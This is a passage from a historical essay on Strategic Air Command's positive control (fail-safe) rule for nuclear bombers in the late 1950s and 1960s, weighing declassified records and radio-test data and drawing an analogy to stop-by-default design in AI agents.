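# Positive control of nuclear bombers and stopping by default in AI agents

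## Why bombers were launched before a decision to attack

Positive control was a rule of the Strategic Air Command (SAC), the part of the US Air Force that ran the country's long-range nuclear bombers and land-based missiles until 1992. It let a commander launch armed bombers on warning of an attack, before anyone had decided to go to war. Each crew flew towards its target as far as the fail-safe point, a set place outside enemy territory. The crew then turned back unless it had received a coded order to continue, the go-code, and checked that it was genuine. *Launch on Warning* (Burr, 2001), a collection of declassified documents, dates President Eisenhower's approval of the system to 1958.

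People who build AI agents, which are AI systems that use software tools over many steps to complete a task, face a similar choice. An agent can keep working until someone tells it to stop, or it can stop unless someone tells it to continue. The Air Force reached its own answer while solving a narrower problem, which was that its bombers might be destroyed on the ground before anyone could decide whether to attack.

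### Bombers on the ground

For its first ten years, Strategic Air Command (SAC) flew from bases that the Soviet Union could hardly reach. General Thomas Power, who took over the command in July 1957, told his crews in a letter that the old plan had allowed a few days to launch a counterattack. Once the Soviet Union had hydrogen bombs and long-range aircraft in the mid-1950s, SAC could no longer count on having that much time. Power's letter is an appendix to SAC's official history of the alert force, *Peace . . . . is our Profession* (1991).

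*Protecting U.S. Power to Strike Back in the 1950's and 1960's* (1956) described how a Soviet attack could destroy American bombers on the ground. It was a secret staff report, usually known as R-290, from RAND, a research organisation under contract to the Air Force. RAND analysts plotted possible attacks on maps, with routes, altitudes, winds and navigation errors. The Strategic Air Command (SAC) then had 29 bomber bases in the United States. A one-megaton bomb would wreck unprotected aircraft more than four nautical miles away, so a single plane that got through could destroy the 65 aircraft standing on a base. In the smallest raid described, 56 Soviet bombers, about two to a base, came in at night through gaps in the radar cover. RAND calculated that this raid would damage or destroy 86 per cent of SAC's bombers.

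The force was so weak because it was slow. SAC's first bomber would need at least an hour to take off after an alarm, but in the 56-plane raid, radar would show suspicious aircraft at most 50 minutes before the first bomb fell. RAND also studied a raid by 148 bombers in which SAC was lucky enough to get four hours' notice. Most of the American aircraft escaped, but no more than 12 per cent left ready for combat, with a full crew and a working bombing system. The others would have had to land somewhere and find fuel, bombs and crewmen, while still vulnerable to a second wave.

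These attacks were worked out only on paper, and they assumed that Soviet crews could carry out a long, closely timed night operation unnoticed. Their account of the American side has some support from outside RAND. Robert Sprague helped direct the Gaither committee, a civilian panel that reported to Eisenhower in November 1957. In American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Robert Sprague, 1986* (1986), he described a visit that September to SAC's headquarters, where General Curtis LeMay had a map with the take-off times from a recent exercise. Sprague concluded that if radar gave the only warning, no bombers would get off the ground. When he repeated this at a lunch with the Secretary of the Air Force, LeMay agreed.

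Sprague was recalling events from almost thirty years earlier, and he got some details wrong. He said that Strategic Air Command (SAC) had a third of its planes in the air around the clock within a week of his briefing to the president, but SAC's own tables list only one bomber on airborne alert in February 1958. His account of the take-off times is more believable because it agrees with what RAND had independently worked out the year before.

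### Minutes of warning

RAND estimated that Soviet bombers would take more than four hours on average to fly from the Distant Early Warning line, a chain of radars across the far north of North America, to SAC's bases. Analysts usually assumed that a ballistic missile would take only half an hour to reach them from the Soviet Union.

The Soviet R-7 rocket first reached its target region on 21 August 1957, on its fourth launch, according to the Presidential Library's *The first soviet intercontinental ballistic rocket R-7 launched*. TASS's *Announcement of Soviet ICBM Test* (1957) made the test public within a week. Planners now had to prepare for a working missile, though it did not shorten warning times that summer because the Soviet government took the R-7 into service only in January 1960. In November 1957, Power told his crews that they could expect a few hours' notice of an attack, and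 that missiles would reduce this to "a mere fraction of an hour".

Estimates of the warning time varied widely, mostly because they assumed radars in different places. A Soviet general, G. I. Pokrovsky, calculated in *Izvestia* that if radar detected a warhead 300 kilometres from its target, moving at six kilometres a second, 50 seconds would remain. The foreign press reported his figures in *Claim for Missile* (Papers Past). Three years before the test, Wohlstetter and Hoffman's *Defending a Strategic Force After 1960* (1954) had allowed two and a half to three minutes with improved radars near the target, which they thought "would barely permit even prayer". They calculated that about 150 missiles could destroy more than 80 per cent of SAC's bombers. Burr notes that the missile-warning radars the United States later built far to the north gave fifteen minutes at best.

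The warning might also be false. A radar echo shows that something is there but very little about why. RAND's analysts pointed out that Soviet training and weather flights could legally cross the ocean section of the warning line so often that the alarms would become meaningless. For radars built to detect missiles, some meteor trails would resemble a missile's path, the sun near the northern horizon would blind the equipment, and Soviet ships or aircraft could jam it at any time from outside territorial waters. RAND was forecasting these missile radar problems, since the radars had not yet been built, but both superpowers did later receive false warnings of attack.

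A stricter test for raising an alarm does not solve this problem. The air defence command counted the unidentified aircraft on its display board and reacted when the number passed a critical level. A low level gave frequent false alarms, but a high one would miss the 56-plane raid, which would have put just one early unknown on the board. RAND recommended a better statistical test, borrowed from factory quality control, which calculates after each new observation how much likelier the evidence is if an attack has begun than if it has not. This test makes better use of the same radar data, but someone still has to set its threshold, and so choose between more false alarms and a greater risk of missing an attack.

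### Always and never

If SAC waited for certainty, which in practice meant waiting for the first explosions, it might have nothing left to launch. But attacking on a warning could start a nuclear war over a meteor mistaken for an attack. RAND's analysts called sending the bombers to strike "the decision to wage World War III".

LeMay seems to have had a third course in mind, which was to strike first. Sprague recalled him saying that SAC's own intelligence would show Soviet bombers massing, and that he would then destroy them before they took off, whatever national policy was. The interviewer told Sprague that Jerome Wiesner, another panel member, remembered a milder remark, that LeMay's job was to make it possible for the president to change his mind. Sprague answered that he had been alone with LeMay at the time. On either version, the temptation to strike first was real, and Wohlstetter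 and Hoffman had predicted that a fragile force would make both sides "trigger happy" if hitting first was the only defence.

Writers on nuclear command describe two demands, called always and never. The weapons must always work when someone with the authority orders their use, even after a surprise attack has killed commanders and cut telephone lines. They must never work otherwise, whether through accident, error, or a crew acting alone. Most measures that help meet one demand make the other harder to meet. An extra code or an extra person to consult makes a mistaken launch less likely but a prompt launch harder. Loaded bombs and standing authority have the opposite effect. RAND's analysts met a small version of this problem when they considered anti-aircraft missiles for SAC's bases. The deadlier the missile, the longer its crew would have to hesitate, since the approaching plane might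 be American.

### Ground alert and airborne alert

Strategic Air Command (SAC) first responded by shortening the time between an order and take-off. On ground alert, SAC kept bombers loaded with weapons and crews close by, ready to take off within fifteen minutes. Two bomber wings tested this from November 1956 to March 1957, with a third of their aircraft on call day and night. Regular ground alert began on 1 October 1957. According to SAC's historians, 11 per cent of the bombers and refuelling tankers were on alert that year. The share reached the planned one-third in 1960 and half in July 1961.

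RAND's figures show how much those minutes mattered. If Soviet bombers flew round the northern radars, more than half of SAC's bases would have under an hour's notice. With a third of the force on one-hour alert, at most 15 per cent of all the bombers would survive ready for combat. If that third were on fifteen-minute alert instead, nearly all of it would survive, but nearly all the other bombers would be destroyed.

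Airborne alert kept some armed bombers in the air at all times, so they did not have to take off when an attack came. In a trial from March to June 1959, one wing kept five B-52s in the air continuously, with each crew flying for 24 hours supported by tankers. Airborne alert was expensive and protected few aircraft. RAND had estimated in 1956 that spending $3.4 billion over six years would raise the share of SAC's planes in the air from 4 to 9 per cent, and that their tanks would on average be less than half full when an attack came. SAC's tables list at most twelve bombers in the air at the end of any year, and the flights stopped in 1968.

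Most of the force therefore still depended on a timely order to take off. The bombers needed fifteen minutes to get airborne and the radars gave fifteen minutes of warning, which left no slack. Robert McNamara, as Secretary of Defense, assured a senator in 1961 that fifteen minutes was enough to assess the warning, gather the president and his advisers, and launch every alert bomber. Burr doubts that the plan was workable, at least for the missiles that McNamara included in it. Bombers could be sure of escaping only if they took off on the warning, while people were still checking whether it was true.

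RAND's analysts had preferred to protect the bombers from missiles with concrete shelters. They estimated that about 250 inaccurate Soviet missiles could destroy 80 per cent of an unprotected force, but that it would take 16,800 to do the same if strong shelters covered the aircraft. Power gave shelters only a minor role. He told his crews that the alert force was the only way to make sure that some of SAC survived, and his preference for it made the rules for launched bombers so important.

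### Stop by default

Writers often credit R-290 with proposing the fail-safe procedure, and the hundred-page report does describe one in a few lines. Among the preparatory steps that SAC might take on ambiguous evidence, it lists sending bombers off ready to strike, on the understanding that they would return from a set point "unless they receive an order to continue". It adds that without such a procedure the order to take off was nearly the final decision, and that without any means of recall it was the final decision. The procedure is not among the report's itemised recommendations, and half of the proposed $3.4 billion was to go on making SAC harder to hit, chiefly with aircraft shelters. R-290 is good evidence that the idea was on paper by September 1956, but it cannot show that SAC got the idea from RAND.

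RAND's analysts saw that launching bombers before a decision to attack would help with the problem of uncertain warning. If taking off committed nobody to war, SAC could launch on weak evidence and be wrong fairly often. The analysts even thought that false alarms would be useful practice. But they also saw that an enemy could provoke a launch with a feint, wait for the bombers to go home, and attack soon after they landed.

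A design like this is stop by default, meaning that activity halts unless a valid message arrives. Train air brakes work this way. Pressure in a pipe along the train holds the brakes off, so if a hose breaks and the pressure escapes, the train stops without anyone sending a signal. The opposite design is go by default, in which activity continues until a valid stop message arrives. With a fire alarm, for example, people in the building carry on until they hear it, so they also carry on if the bell is broken.

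Positive control was stop by default, because crews turned back unless told to continue. Relying only on recall, an order for bombers already on their way to come back, is go by default, because crews who don't receive the order will attack. As a rough calculation, suppose 100 bombers take off on a false alarm, and any radio message has a 99 per cent chance of reaching each one, independently of the rest. If the crews will attack unless recalled, there is about a 63 per cent chance that at least one misses the message and bombs its target. If they will turn back unless told to continue, a missed message does no harm. In a real war, with the same radio and positive control, about one bomber in a hundred would miss the order to continue and fly home. That loss is small, but it would be crippling if the enemy could block the messages.

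A bomber crew that heard nothing at the fail-safe point could not tell why. The president might have decided against war, or the transmitter might have been destroyed. The RAND report R-290 describes a similar problem in the telephone network. Long-distance lines carried a continuous signal, and its loss rang an alarm at the exchanges at the other end. RAND thought this might be the beginnings of an automatic bomb detector, but wanted other sensors beside it because a storm or a fire could also cut a line.

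Bombers could be launched before a decision to attack because they could be recalled. A bomber has a crew who can listen and change course, takes hours to reach its target, and can carry enough fuel to return. A ballistic missile fires its engines for the first few minutes and then coasts to its target, with nobody aboard and no means of returning. Burr therefore notes that missiles could have no positive control. In July 1960 the planning board of the National Security Council, the president's forum for defence policy, doubted that the United States would ever launch "irrecallable" missiles on a warning system's signal alone, and asked for reliable detectors of actual explosions instead. RAND had made the same distinction about the bomber force's pilotless decoys, which were meant to confuse Soviet defences. The decoys could not turn back, so SAC would have to hold them on the ground until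 it had firm proof of an attack, by which time they would probably be too late to help the bombers.

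## What official records say crews had to do

Bomber crews learned the rule about turning back in a briefing before take-off. General Thomas White, the Air Force Chief of Staff, explained this on 10 March 1958 in a top secret paper to the Joint Chiefs of Staff (JCS), the heads of the armed services. The paper is now public as the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum From Chief of Staff, USAF, to the JCS*. White called the procedure "Fail Safe", but officials had renamed it positive control by the end of May.

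White explained the principle in one paragraph and left out most of the steps. Time's *The Safety Catch On the Deterrent*, from the same year, describes them in more detail. The article defended SAC against Soviet charges about its flights and repeated an assurance from General Nathan Twining, the chairman of the JCS, that the system was foolproof. It is close to the Air Force's own case, so it is most reliable where the secret papers agree with it.

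### From the warning to the fail-safe point

Time reported that SAC went on alert when radar operators saw shapes they could not identify. General Power or a deputy, in the underground command post near Omaha, then chose one of scores of prepared war plans, and headquarters sent the order to any or all of about 70 bases. The alert bombers stayed on the ground until that order came.

The secret papers differ on how good the warning had to be. White told SAC to launch in "a defense emergency", which his memorandum did not define. That June, American and British officials used a different test in Murphy and Dean's *Report to the President and the Prime Minister* (1958), which said that SAC's commander could launch on "tactical warning", meaning information which positively indicated that an attack was under way or had already happened. White seems to have wanted a looser test. He expected the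 future warning radars to pick up false targets, and he thought that launching the bombers would be "most appropriate" while nobody could be sure. A commander who followed the June definition strictly would have had to wait for better evidence and would have lost part of the procedure's benefit.

The launch order allowed crews to fly only as far as the fail-safe point, which varied from mission to mission. According to Time, they took off without knowing whether the mission was a test or real. The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 367th Meeting of the National Security Council* records Donald Quarles, the Deputy Secretary of Defense, as saying that SAC had planned these operations carefully to avoid setting off the Soviet early warning system. In 1961, the first wave of bombers would have needed about six hours to fly from their bases to the line where they had to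 turn back.

Those hours gave SAC time to find out whether the alarm was real. If it was false, Time expected headquarters to recall the bombers long before they reached the fail-safe point. A crew that missed the recall would keep flying to the fail-safe point and turn back there, so the missed message would waste only fuel and flying time. Positive control made stopping the default only at the fail-safe point, and until then crews flew on unless someone called them back.

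### Checking the go-code

According to Time, a crew that received the go-code first checked the order with its base command. It then made several cross-checks of the message and the radio frequency, in case an enemy had sent a decoy. Finally, it needed another order confirming the first, and could not attack without it.

Requiring a second message makes a false go-code less likely to start an attack, but it also makes crews more likely to miss a real order. If each message had a 90 per cent chance of getting through, independently of the other, only 81 per cent of crews would receive both. White wrote of a single "go" word, and Murphy and Dean wrote only of "further definite instructions", so Time is the only one of these sources that reports a second confirmation.

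An Air Force film from 1963–64, *SAC Command Post*, supports the general outline. In the film, bomber crews must act together to drop their weapons, beginning with authenticating the order. Burr (2010) thinks the Air Force probably made the film to answer novels and films about unauthorised nuclear war, such as *Dr. Strangelove*, though he found no evidence that anyone ever showed it.

Once a crew had accepted the go-code, it would fly on to its target and attack unless a later message stopped it. Time reported that such a message could recall the aircraft at any moment before the bombs dropped, but insiders later disputed this.

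The president normally made the decision behind a go-code. Under Murphy and Dean's procedure, he would authorise the JCS to put the war plans into effect, and they would state that commanders could use atomic weapons. Time reported that a group of top officials in Washington could give the order if the president was unable to act. Burr adds that Eisenhower's administration began a secret programme of predelegation, which gave others authority in advance to use nuclear weapons in some emergencies. A crew could therefore authenticate an order without knowing who had made the decision.

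### Who authorised the launch

In October 1957, Power had no authority to use the weapons and could not count on a quick decision to launch. He complained to White in a letter (Strategic Air Command, 1957) that having overseas bombers ready in thirty minutes would hardly make them less vulnerable if he needed two hours to get a decision to launch them, even "on a recall basis". He wanted the response to a hostile act to be "essentially automatic". He also wrote that if he gambled and sent the weapons towards their targets without authority to use them, he might end up worse off than if he had kept them on the ground.

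White gave him part of what he wanted. On 1 March 1958, he instructed SAC's commander to launch the alert force automatically in a defense emergency, under the fail-safe rule. In a memorandum nine days later, he "hereby informed" the JCS of the instruction, without asking for permission, and reported that SAC had passed the "go" word to 95 per cent of the aircraft in its tests.

One online copy of the memorandum, the U.S. Air Force's *Launching of the Strategic Air Command Alert Force* (1958), is dated 10 March 1956. This must be a copying error, because White refers in it to his instruction of 1 March 1958. A document list from the Office of the Historian also gives 10 March 1958. The wrong date would put White's order several months before RAND's analysts described the idea in September 1956.

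Eisenhower's role is less certain than Burr suggests by describing it simply as approval. According to minutes published by the State Department's Office of the Historian, Eisenhower asked about the procedure at a National Security Council meeting on 3 April, a month after White's instruction. At the end of May, Quarles reported the JCS's answers, and Eisenhower agreed with them. The formal action Eisenhower approved on 1 June records only that the Council "noted and discussed" an oral report. The Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume III* is similarly cautious, saying that he "seemed to be generally satisfied" with SAC's preparedness and safeguards.

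White probably gave the order to launch on warning, and Eisenhower accepted the arrangement afterwards. His acceptance can fairly count as approval, but the minutes do not show him creating the system or issuing the launch order himself. Burr also wrote that "national authorities" could order the bombers into the air. In the 1958 papers, SAC's commander could do that without asking anyone, but he needed higher authority to send them on to their targets.

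### Messages to bombers already in the air

From 15 September to 15 December 1958, SAC tested airborne alert with B-52s in a trial called Head Start. The bombers flew from Loring Air Force Base in Maine over Canada and Greenland, and refuelled from tankers on the way. Because the crews were already airborne, they needed a go-code but no launch order.

SAC headquarters sent the crews frequent radio messages called Foxtrots, which they did not have to answer. Burr explains that a "no test" Foxtrot, unlike the others, would "commit the crew to combat". The bombers kept to their planned circuit unless a go-code arrived.

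The steady traffic gave crews practice, and a long silence would have been a reason to suspect a radio fault. But crews did not reply to Foxtrots, so headquarters could not tell from sending one whether an aircraft had received it. The Foxtrots also do not seem to have been a heartbeat, a regular signal whose absence is treated as a reason to stop, since Burr mentions no rule that sent a crew home if the messages ceased.

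Eisenhower kept separate control over the weapons. For the first few weeks, the Head Start crews flew the route without nuclear bombs. He did not let them carry the bombs until mid-October, perhaps because a bomber might crash on take-off or landing.

### The Red Dot orders of 1964

By 1964, SAC had numbered orders that separated launching from attacking. The National Security Archive's *Declassification of Red Dot "Emergency War Orders" from 1964* made them public. A forum post, *soviet invasion nuclear targets thread*, contains a longer commentary, apparently the Archive's own text, describing a secret checklist that the 55th Strategic Reconnaissance Wing used in Kansas in September 1964. That wing had reconnaissance aircraft and Atlas missiles rather than bombers, but the orders applied to all of SAC. The commentary is second-hand, and its writer guesses at some of the meanings.

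| Order | Effect on bombers |
|---|---|
| Red Dot 1 | Launch the bombers on daily alert, as far as the fail-safe point |
| Red Dot 2 | Launch the bombers that SAC had made ready more recently, with the same limit |
| Red Dot 3 | Launch both of these groups and a reserve force, with the same limit |
| Red Dot 4 | Go on to the targets |

Another series, the Blue Dot messages, covered preparation. When the alarm sounded, a B-52 crew would start the engines while decoding a message from the base's command post. If the message was Blue Dot AA7, the crew would shut the engines down and wait in the aircraft, ready to leave. The crew could take off only on a Red Dot order.

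The commentary's writer thought that in a surprise attack SAC could presumably send Red Dot 4 at once. The bombers would then fly straight to their targets, without stopping at the fail-safe point or needing another message. If that is right, commanders could skip positive control. Red Dot 4 also launched the missiles. Red Dot 7 may have been an order to call off an attack, but its name, "Strike Execution Big Jump", doesn't make this clear.

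### Turning home or circling

The records differ on what a crew did if it reached the fail-safe point and heard nothing. White and Time's writers said it flew home. In Burr's 2001 account, bombers circled in the Arctic until they received orders to attack or return. The *soviet invasion nuclear targets thread* also describes them circling, whether they had taken off from ground alert or were already on airborne alert.

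The evidence that crews on ground alert in 1958 had to turn home is strong, because Eisenhower asked about this. On 3 April, he asked whether crews could wait for a set time in a set area instead of going straight back, which would have given leaders longer to decide without giving up the chance to use the bombers. According to the Office of the Historian's minutes, the JCS liked the idea but said the war plan already stretched each aircraft's range to the limit to cover all the targets. Only a small percentage of the force could circle unless the winds were extremely favourable.

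The previous autumn, Strategic Air Command expected to have 157 bombers on alert in January 1958, of which 140 would fly to their targets without refuelling. So a crew that used up fuel while waiting might not have enough left to reach its target and then a base where it could land.

Airborne alert worked differently from the start. The Head Start crews of 1958 flew a continuous circuit, supported by tankers, and stayed on it if they received no message. The general statements about circling may come from applying this practice to bombers launched from the ground.

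It is less clear what ground-alert crews did by 1964. In the film of 1963–64, bombers launched on warning go home if no go-code arrives, but in the commentary on the Red Dot orders they circle. Both could be true if crews circled until they had just enough fuel left to return, though neither source mentions such a limit. The commentary's writer also thought circling bombers could visibly show resolve during a slowly worsening crisis. That use of the procedure would have differed from the one Quarles described in 1958, when the JCS expected the Soviet Union not to recognise a positive control launch.

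### British bombers

Britain's nuclear V-bombers are called the Medium Bomber Force in the 1958 papers. Murphy and Dean described how the force would respond to two kinds of warning. If intelligence suggested that an enemy meant to attack, the Royal Air Force would get as many bombers ready as it could. If radar or other means showed that an attack was imminent, the bombers already at readiness would be available for "instant retaliatory action" while the others prepared.

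The prime minister would speak personally with the president about a joint decision to attack. If they agreed, the prime minister would authorise the chairman of the British Chiefs of Staff Committee to carry out the war plans. Censors removed several passages from the British procedure before its release, including most of the part on short warning. The remaining text has no rule that V-bombers had to turn back at a set line unless they received further orders, but the removed passages could have contained one.

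The procedure for SAC's bombers at British bases is clearer. SAC's commander could launch them under positive control when he received tactical warning. The president and prime minister would decide together whether to commit the bombers to an attack, but Murphy and Dean did not require the two leaders to talk before take-off.

### Orders and conduct

White told the JCS that the procedure gave "positive assurance" that the bombers would not go on without instructions, and that a false alarm would not carry "the slightest risk". But a bomber would turn back only if its crew followed their briefing. Don Clawson, a former Air Force pilot quoted by Burr, wrote in 2003 that SAC had relied totally on the integrity of its B-52 crews, and that the aircraft had no electronic lock to keep a crew from arming and dropping its bombs.

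White's memorandum is good evidence of what crews were supposed to do. A crew that launched under his order of 1 March 1958 and flew on without receiving the "go" word would have been disobeying its instructions. SAC probably taught its crews this rule, since it was running flights to test whether the "go" word reached them. But a written order can't prove what crews would have done after hours in the air, perhaps believing that the war had started and that their base had been destroyed.

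An official description can also mislead by leaving something out. The film *SAC Command Post* showed presidential orders, authentication and crew members acting together, all of which were real parts of the system. It did not mention predelegation, and Burr thinks it passed over how far bomber crews could act on their own. A viewer who knew only the film would have concluded that no SAC bomber could attack without a decision by the president.

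## What the radio tests measured

A crew had to turn back at the fail-safe point unless it received a message to go on. The number of bombers that would attack when ordered therefore depended on how well the radio worked. In October 1957, General Power wrote to General LeMay, by then the Air Force's Vice Chief of Staff, that redirecting the strike force by high-frequency radio after launch would be "next to impossible".

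Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues (1975) quote this letter in *The Evolution of U.S. Strategic Command and Control and Warning, 1945-1972*, a secret history for the Department of Defense. They think Power was probably overstating his case, but they agree that he had a real problem, because messages to the bombers went through distant offshore stations, which SAC could reach only by indirect channels. Their account of the radio tests comes from SAC's own command history.

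Power wanted a new system using single-sideband radio, a technique for long-range voice messages. The system would cost millions of dollars, so SAC first tested positive control.

### NOAHS ARK

The test, called NOAHS ARK, ran from 15 November 1957 to 15 January 1958. SAC grouped the alert force's outbound routes into 12 general routes, with several ground radio stations along each. Some stations used high frequencies, which can travel thousands of kilometres by bouncing off the upper atmosphere. Others used ultra-high frequencies, which reach only aircraft above the station's horizon.

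SAC headquarters sent the go-code through the Air Force's global communications network to the ground stations. The crew called selected stations along its route, and a station passed on the code once it was in contact with the crew. The crew had to receive the code before reaching the fail-safe point. After the mission, the crew reported to headquarters what message it had received.

SAC flew 65 missions, of which 50 (77 per cent) succeeded. It had planned more, since each of its main subdivisions was to schedule at least six missions on every route, or at least 72 per subdivision.

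According to Wainstein and colleagues, the main difficulties were poor briefing of crews and shortcomings at the air defence and communications facilities that supported the flights. They do not say how many of the 15 failures each caused. Because crews had to call the stations themselves, a crew that had not understood its instructions could miss the code even if every radio worked.

Wainstein and colleagues conclude that the concept "proved basically reliable". That seems generous, since nearly a quarter of the missions failed, though SAC could hope to correct both main faults. The failures were also a weak argument for buying new radios, because a better radio would do little to help a crew that had not learned how to get the code.

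The success rate is uncertain because there were only 65 missions. If every mission had the same chance of success, independently of the others, the 95 per cent confidence interval would run from roughly 65 to 85 per cent. The true uncertainty is probably greater, because missions on the same route relied on the same stations, and one badly run station could have caused several of them to fail.

### White's figure of 95 per cent

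General White's figure of 95 per cent, in his memorandum of 10 March 1958, covered "the mission aircraft tested". According to the text published by the Office of the Historian, SAC had run these tests "during the past few months". White did not name the tests, give their dates or say how many aircraft took part. He expected better equipment and procedures to bring the figure close to 100 per cent.

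White counted aircraft, whereas the NOAHS ARK figures are for missions, which could include more than one aircraft. When two bombers flew together, the mission success rate would tend to be lower than the aircraft rate if both had to receive the code, and higher if one was enough. Wainstein and colleagues do not say what counted as a successful mission or how many aircraft flew.

The periods may differ too. White could have included flights after 15 January or meant other tests altogether. If he meant only NOAHS ARK, and every mission had been a single aircraft, his figure would have required about 62 successes instead of 50, a gap that chance would be unlikely to explain. But neither document shows that these conditions held, so the two figures neither contradict each other nor show that SAC improved from 77 to 95 per cent.

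The NOAHS ARK result is better evidence than White's percentage because it includes a count, a method and reasons for failure. White was defending an order he had already given, and nobody can check his percentage without knowing how many aircraft it covered.

### Single-sideband radio

An ordinary voice transmitter of the 1950s sent a steady carrier wave with a band of voice frequencies, called a sideband, on each side of it. Either sideband contains everything needed to reproduce the speech, so a single-sideband transmitter sends just one, without the carrier, and the receiver puts the carrier back. According to Time's *Science*, this made a transmitter at least four times as potent as an ordinary one of the same power. The signal also took up less of the crowded radio spectrum.

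LeMay and his deputy at SAC, General Francis Griswold, were keen radio amateurs. In 1956, Griswold put a standard amateur single-sideband set in his own plane and kept in touch with LeMay throughout a flight to the Far East. He told Time that SAC had first thought of using the technique for positive control. The bombers' routes crossed the Arctic, where charged particles from the sun make the upper atmosphere absorb radio signals. Griswold thought single sideband could get through this zone if any radio could, and that otherwise SAC could relay messages around it.

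In July 1956, Colonel John Bestic of SAC spoke by radio from Thule in Greenland to the South Pole, Australia and Pakistan. Another SAC officer, flying from Greenland to Alaska, reached Dhahran on the Persian Gulf through relays in England, Omaha and North Africa. These calls show that the radio could work over such distances, but they don't show how often it would work.

In a 1959 trial by the manufacturer, engineers followed the new sets through 232 missions by six B-52 bombers and four KC-135 tankers. Collins Radio Company's *Operational Evaluation of Production AN/ARC-58 Radio Set* (1960) rated 92.7 per cent of the missions satisfactory. The rate was 97.6 per cent for the tankers and 86.9 per cent for the bombers. Of the 14 unsatisfactory bomber missions, four were due to faults in the radio set, four to other equipment, four to operator error, one to a maintenance fault and one to an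 unknown cause. One tanker operator complained that he had not had enough instruction to use the set, much like the badly briefed crews in NOAHS ARK.

Collins also calculated a success rate of 96.3 per cent for the bombers by leaving out failures that were not the radio set's fault. That is a fair way to judge a radio, but a crew can also miss the go-code because of a broken antenna. Even the lower figure may overstate the system's reliability, because Collins counted a mission as satisfactory if communication was possible despite some difficulty. This category included a tanker flight whose operator reported that he could reach no station after the halfway point. The trial measured ordinary radio contact and did not test whether crews received a go-code by a deadline.

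By March 1960, SAC had four single-sideband ground stations working for its bombers. Wainstein and colleagues write that SAC could now count on positive control "with a high degree of reliability", but they give no delivery rate for the new system. Radio-Electronics' *Strategic Air Command Communications* (1960) reported that SAC's narrowband radio was 95 per cent reliable. The magazine treated the ground-to-air bomber network, called Short Order, separately, so this figure does not confirm White's claim.

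### Jamming, blackout and attack

The tests took place in peacetime, when nobody was trying to stop the messages. In a war, an enemy could jam single-sideband radio by transmitting noise on the same frequencies, and nuclear explosions could black it out by disturbing the upper atmosphere that carried the signals. The transmitters were also fixed and unprotected against bombs, so an enemy who knew their locations could destroy them. There were only four stations, so losing even one could have left a large part of the force hard to reach.

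Someone also had to send the go-code. In September 1960, the Weapons Systems Evaluation Group, a Pentagon research body, studied how nuclear command would survive an attack in the mid-1960s. Wainstein and colleagues quote its conclusion that the command posts were an even greater weakness than the links between them. A few weapons on Washington and the main headquarters might leave nobody able to order an attack, whereas in NOAHS ARK headquarters was always there to send the code.

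SAC knew about these weaknesses and had asked in September 1958 for a network that could survive an attack, with a flying command post, protected low-frequency stations and rockets that could broadcast emergency messages. The flying command post began continuous operations in February 1961, but most of the network was still unfinished that summer.

One naval study proposed that missile submarines retaliate if a number of shore transmitters, which normally broadcast continuously or at regular intervals, fell silent. This was the reverse of SAC's rule for its bombers. An enemy would have gained nothing by destroying the transmitters, but a widespread technical failure might have started a war. The Navy did not adopt the idea.

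### A hundred bombers

White's figure can illustrate the effect of a missed message under each rule, even if it was too optimistic. Suppose 100 bombers are in the air, every crew follows its instructions, and any message reaches 95 per cent of the crews.

Under stop by default, headquarters sends a go-code when it wants an attack. About five of the 100 bombers do not receive it and turn back, while the other 95 go on. If the alarm is false, headquarters sends nothing and all 100 turn back.

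Under "go by default", headquarters sends a stop message when the alarm is false. About five of the 100 bombers do not receive it and bomb their targets. If the war is real, headquarters sends nothing and all 100 attack.

An average delivery rate does not measure how often a large part of the force would miss the message together. If each of 100 bombers has an independent 5 per cent chance of missing the message, the number that miss it will usually be close to five. But real failures often have a shared cause. If all 100 bombers depend on one transmitter that works 95 per cent of the time, the average number of missed messages is still five, but every crew hears the message 19 times out of 20 and no crew hears it the other time. When the transmitter fails, stop by default would cancel a real attack completely, and go by default would send all 100 bombers to their targets on a false alarm.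 SAC's system was probably between these extremes, since its bombers had separate radios but shared a few ground stations.

Jamming would widen the difference between the rules. If only half the messages got through, stop by default would keep 50 bombers out of a real attack but still send none to war by mistake. Go by default would send 50 to attack on a false alarm.

### Crews that heard nothing

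The example assumes that every crew would turn back if it heard nothing. The radio tests provide almost no evidence for that, because they measured whether a go-code arrived. Positive control prevented an accidental war only if armed crews in a real crisis turned back when no go-code arrived.

The 15 failed missions in NOAHS ARK came closest to testing whether crews would turn back without the code, because at least some crews presumably reached the fail-safe point without it. Wainstein and colleagues do not record what those crews did. Even if all 15 missions turned back correctly, that result would be statistically compatible with a true rate of disobedience as high as 18 per cent. To show with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than one crew in 100 would fly on, SAC would have needed about 300 such flights, with every crew turning back.

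More flights of the same kind would not have settled the question either, because they took place in peacetime and the crews were going home whether or not they received the code. The crews were not carrying fully assembled nuclear weapons, which SAC had never flown before July 1958, according to the *Briefing for the President on SAC Operations with Sealed-Pit Weapons* (1958). A real emergency would also have been more confusing. The Weapons Systems Evaluation Group warned that, after an attack on the high command, officers in airborne aircraft would have "no way of assessing the situation with confidence".

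Time reported in 1958 that SAC's bombers had never flown as far as the fail-safe point in an emergency launch, so no real alarm had yet tested the rule.

SAC did want more realistic practice. In the July 1958 briefing, it asked Eisenhower to let it launch each unit's alert bombers once a year, without notice and with war-ready weapons aboard. The bombers would fly their war routes under positive control, with about 190 flights planned for the first year. These flights would have put armed crews much closer to the conditions of a real launch. But SAC was mainly checking how fast the bombers could leave, since it intended to repeat the exercise only for units that missed its timing standards.

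## What insiders said about turning back and calling back

Daniel Ellsberg asked commanders whether pilots who heard nothing would really turn back, which the radio tests could not show. Ellsberg worked on nuclear war planning at RAND and later leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. In 1959 and 1960 he toured American bases and ships to interview the officers who would carry out a nuclear attack. He published a memoir, *The Doomsday Machine*, in 2017 and retold one of the conversations the next year in an interview with The Real News Network.

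### "Most of them"

The conversation took place at Kunsan, a small air base in South Korea. The major in command had ten single-seat planes, each with a 1.1-megaton bomb slung underneath. Ellsberg estimated that together they carried about five times the explosive power of all the bombs the United States dropped in the Second World War.

Kunsan was not a SAC base, but positive control had spread beyond SAC. In *The JCS Single Integrated Operational Plan—1962 (SIOP-62)* (1961), a briefing on the war plan, the Joint Chiefs of Staff told President Kennedy that the regional commanders could also launch aircraft under this rule. The major at Kunsan, however, had orders never to launch his planes on warning, because the base was too close to enemy territory.

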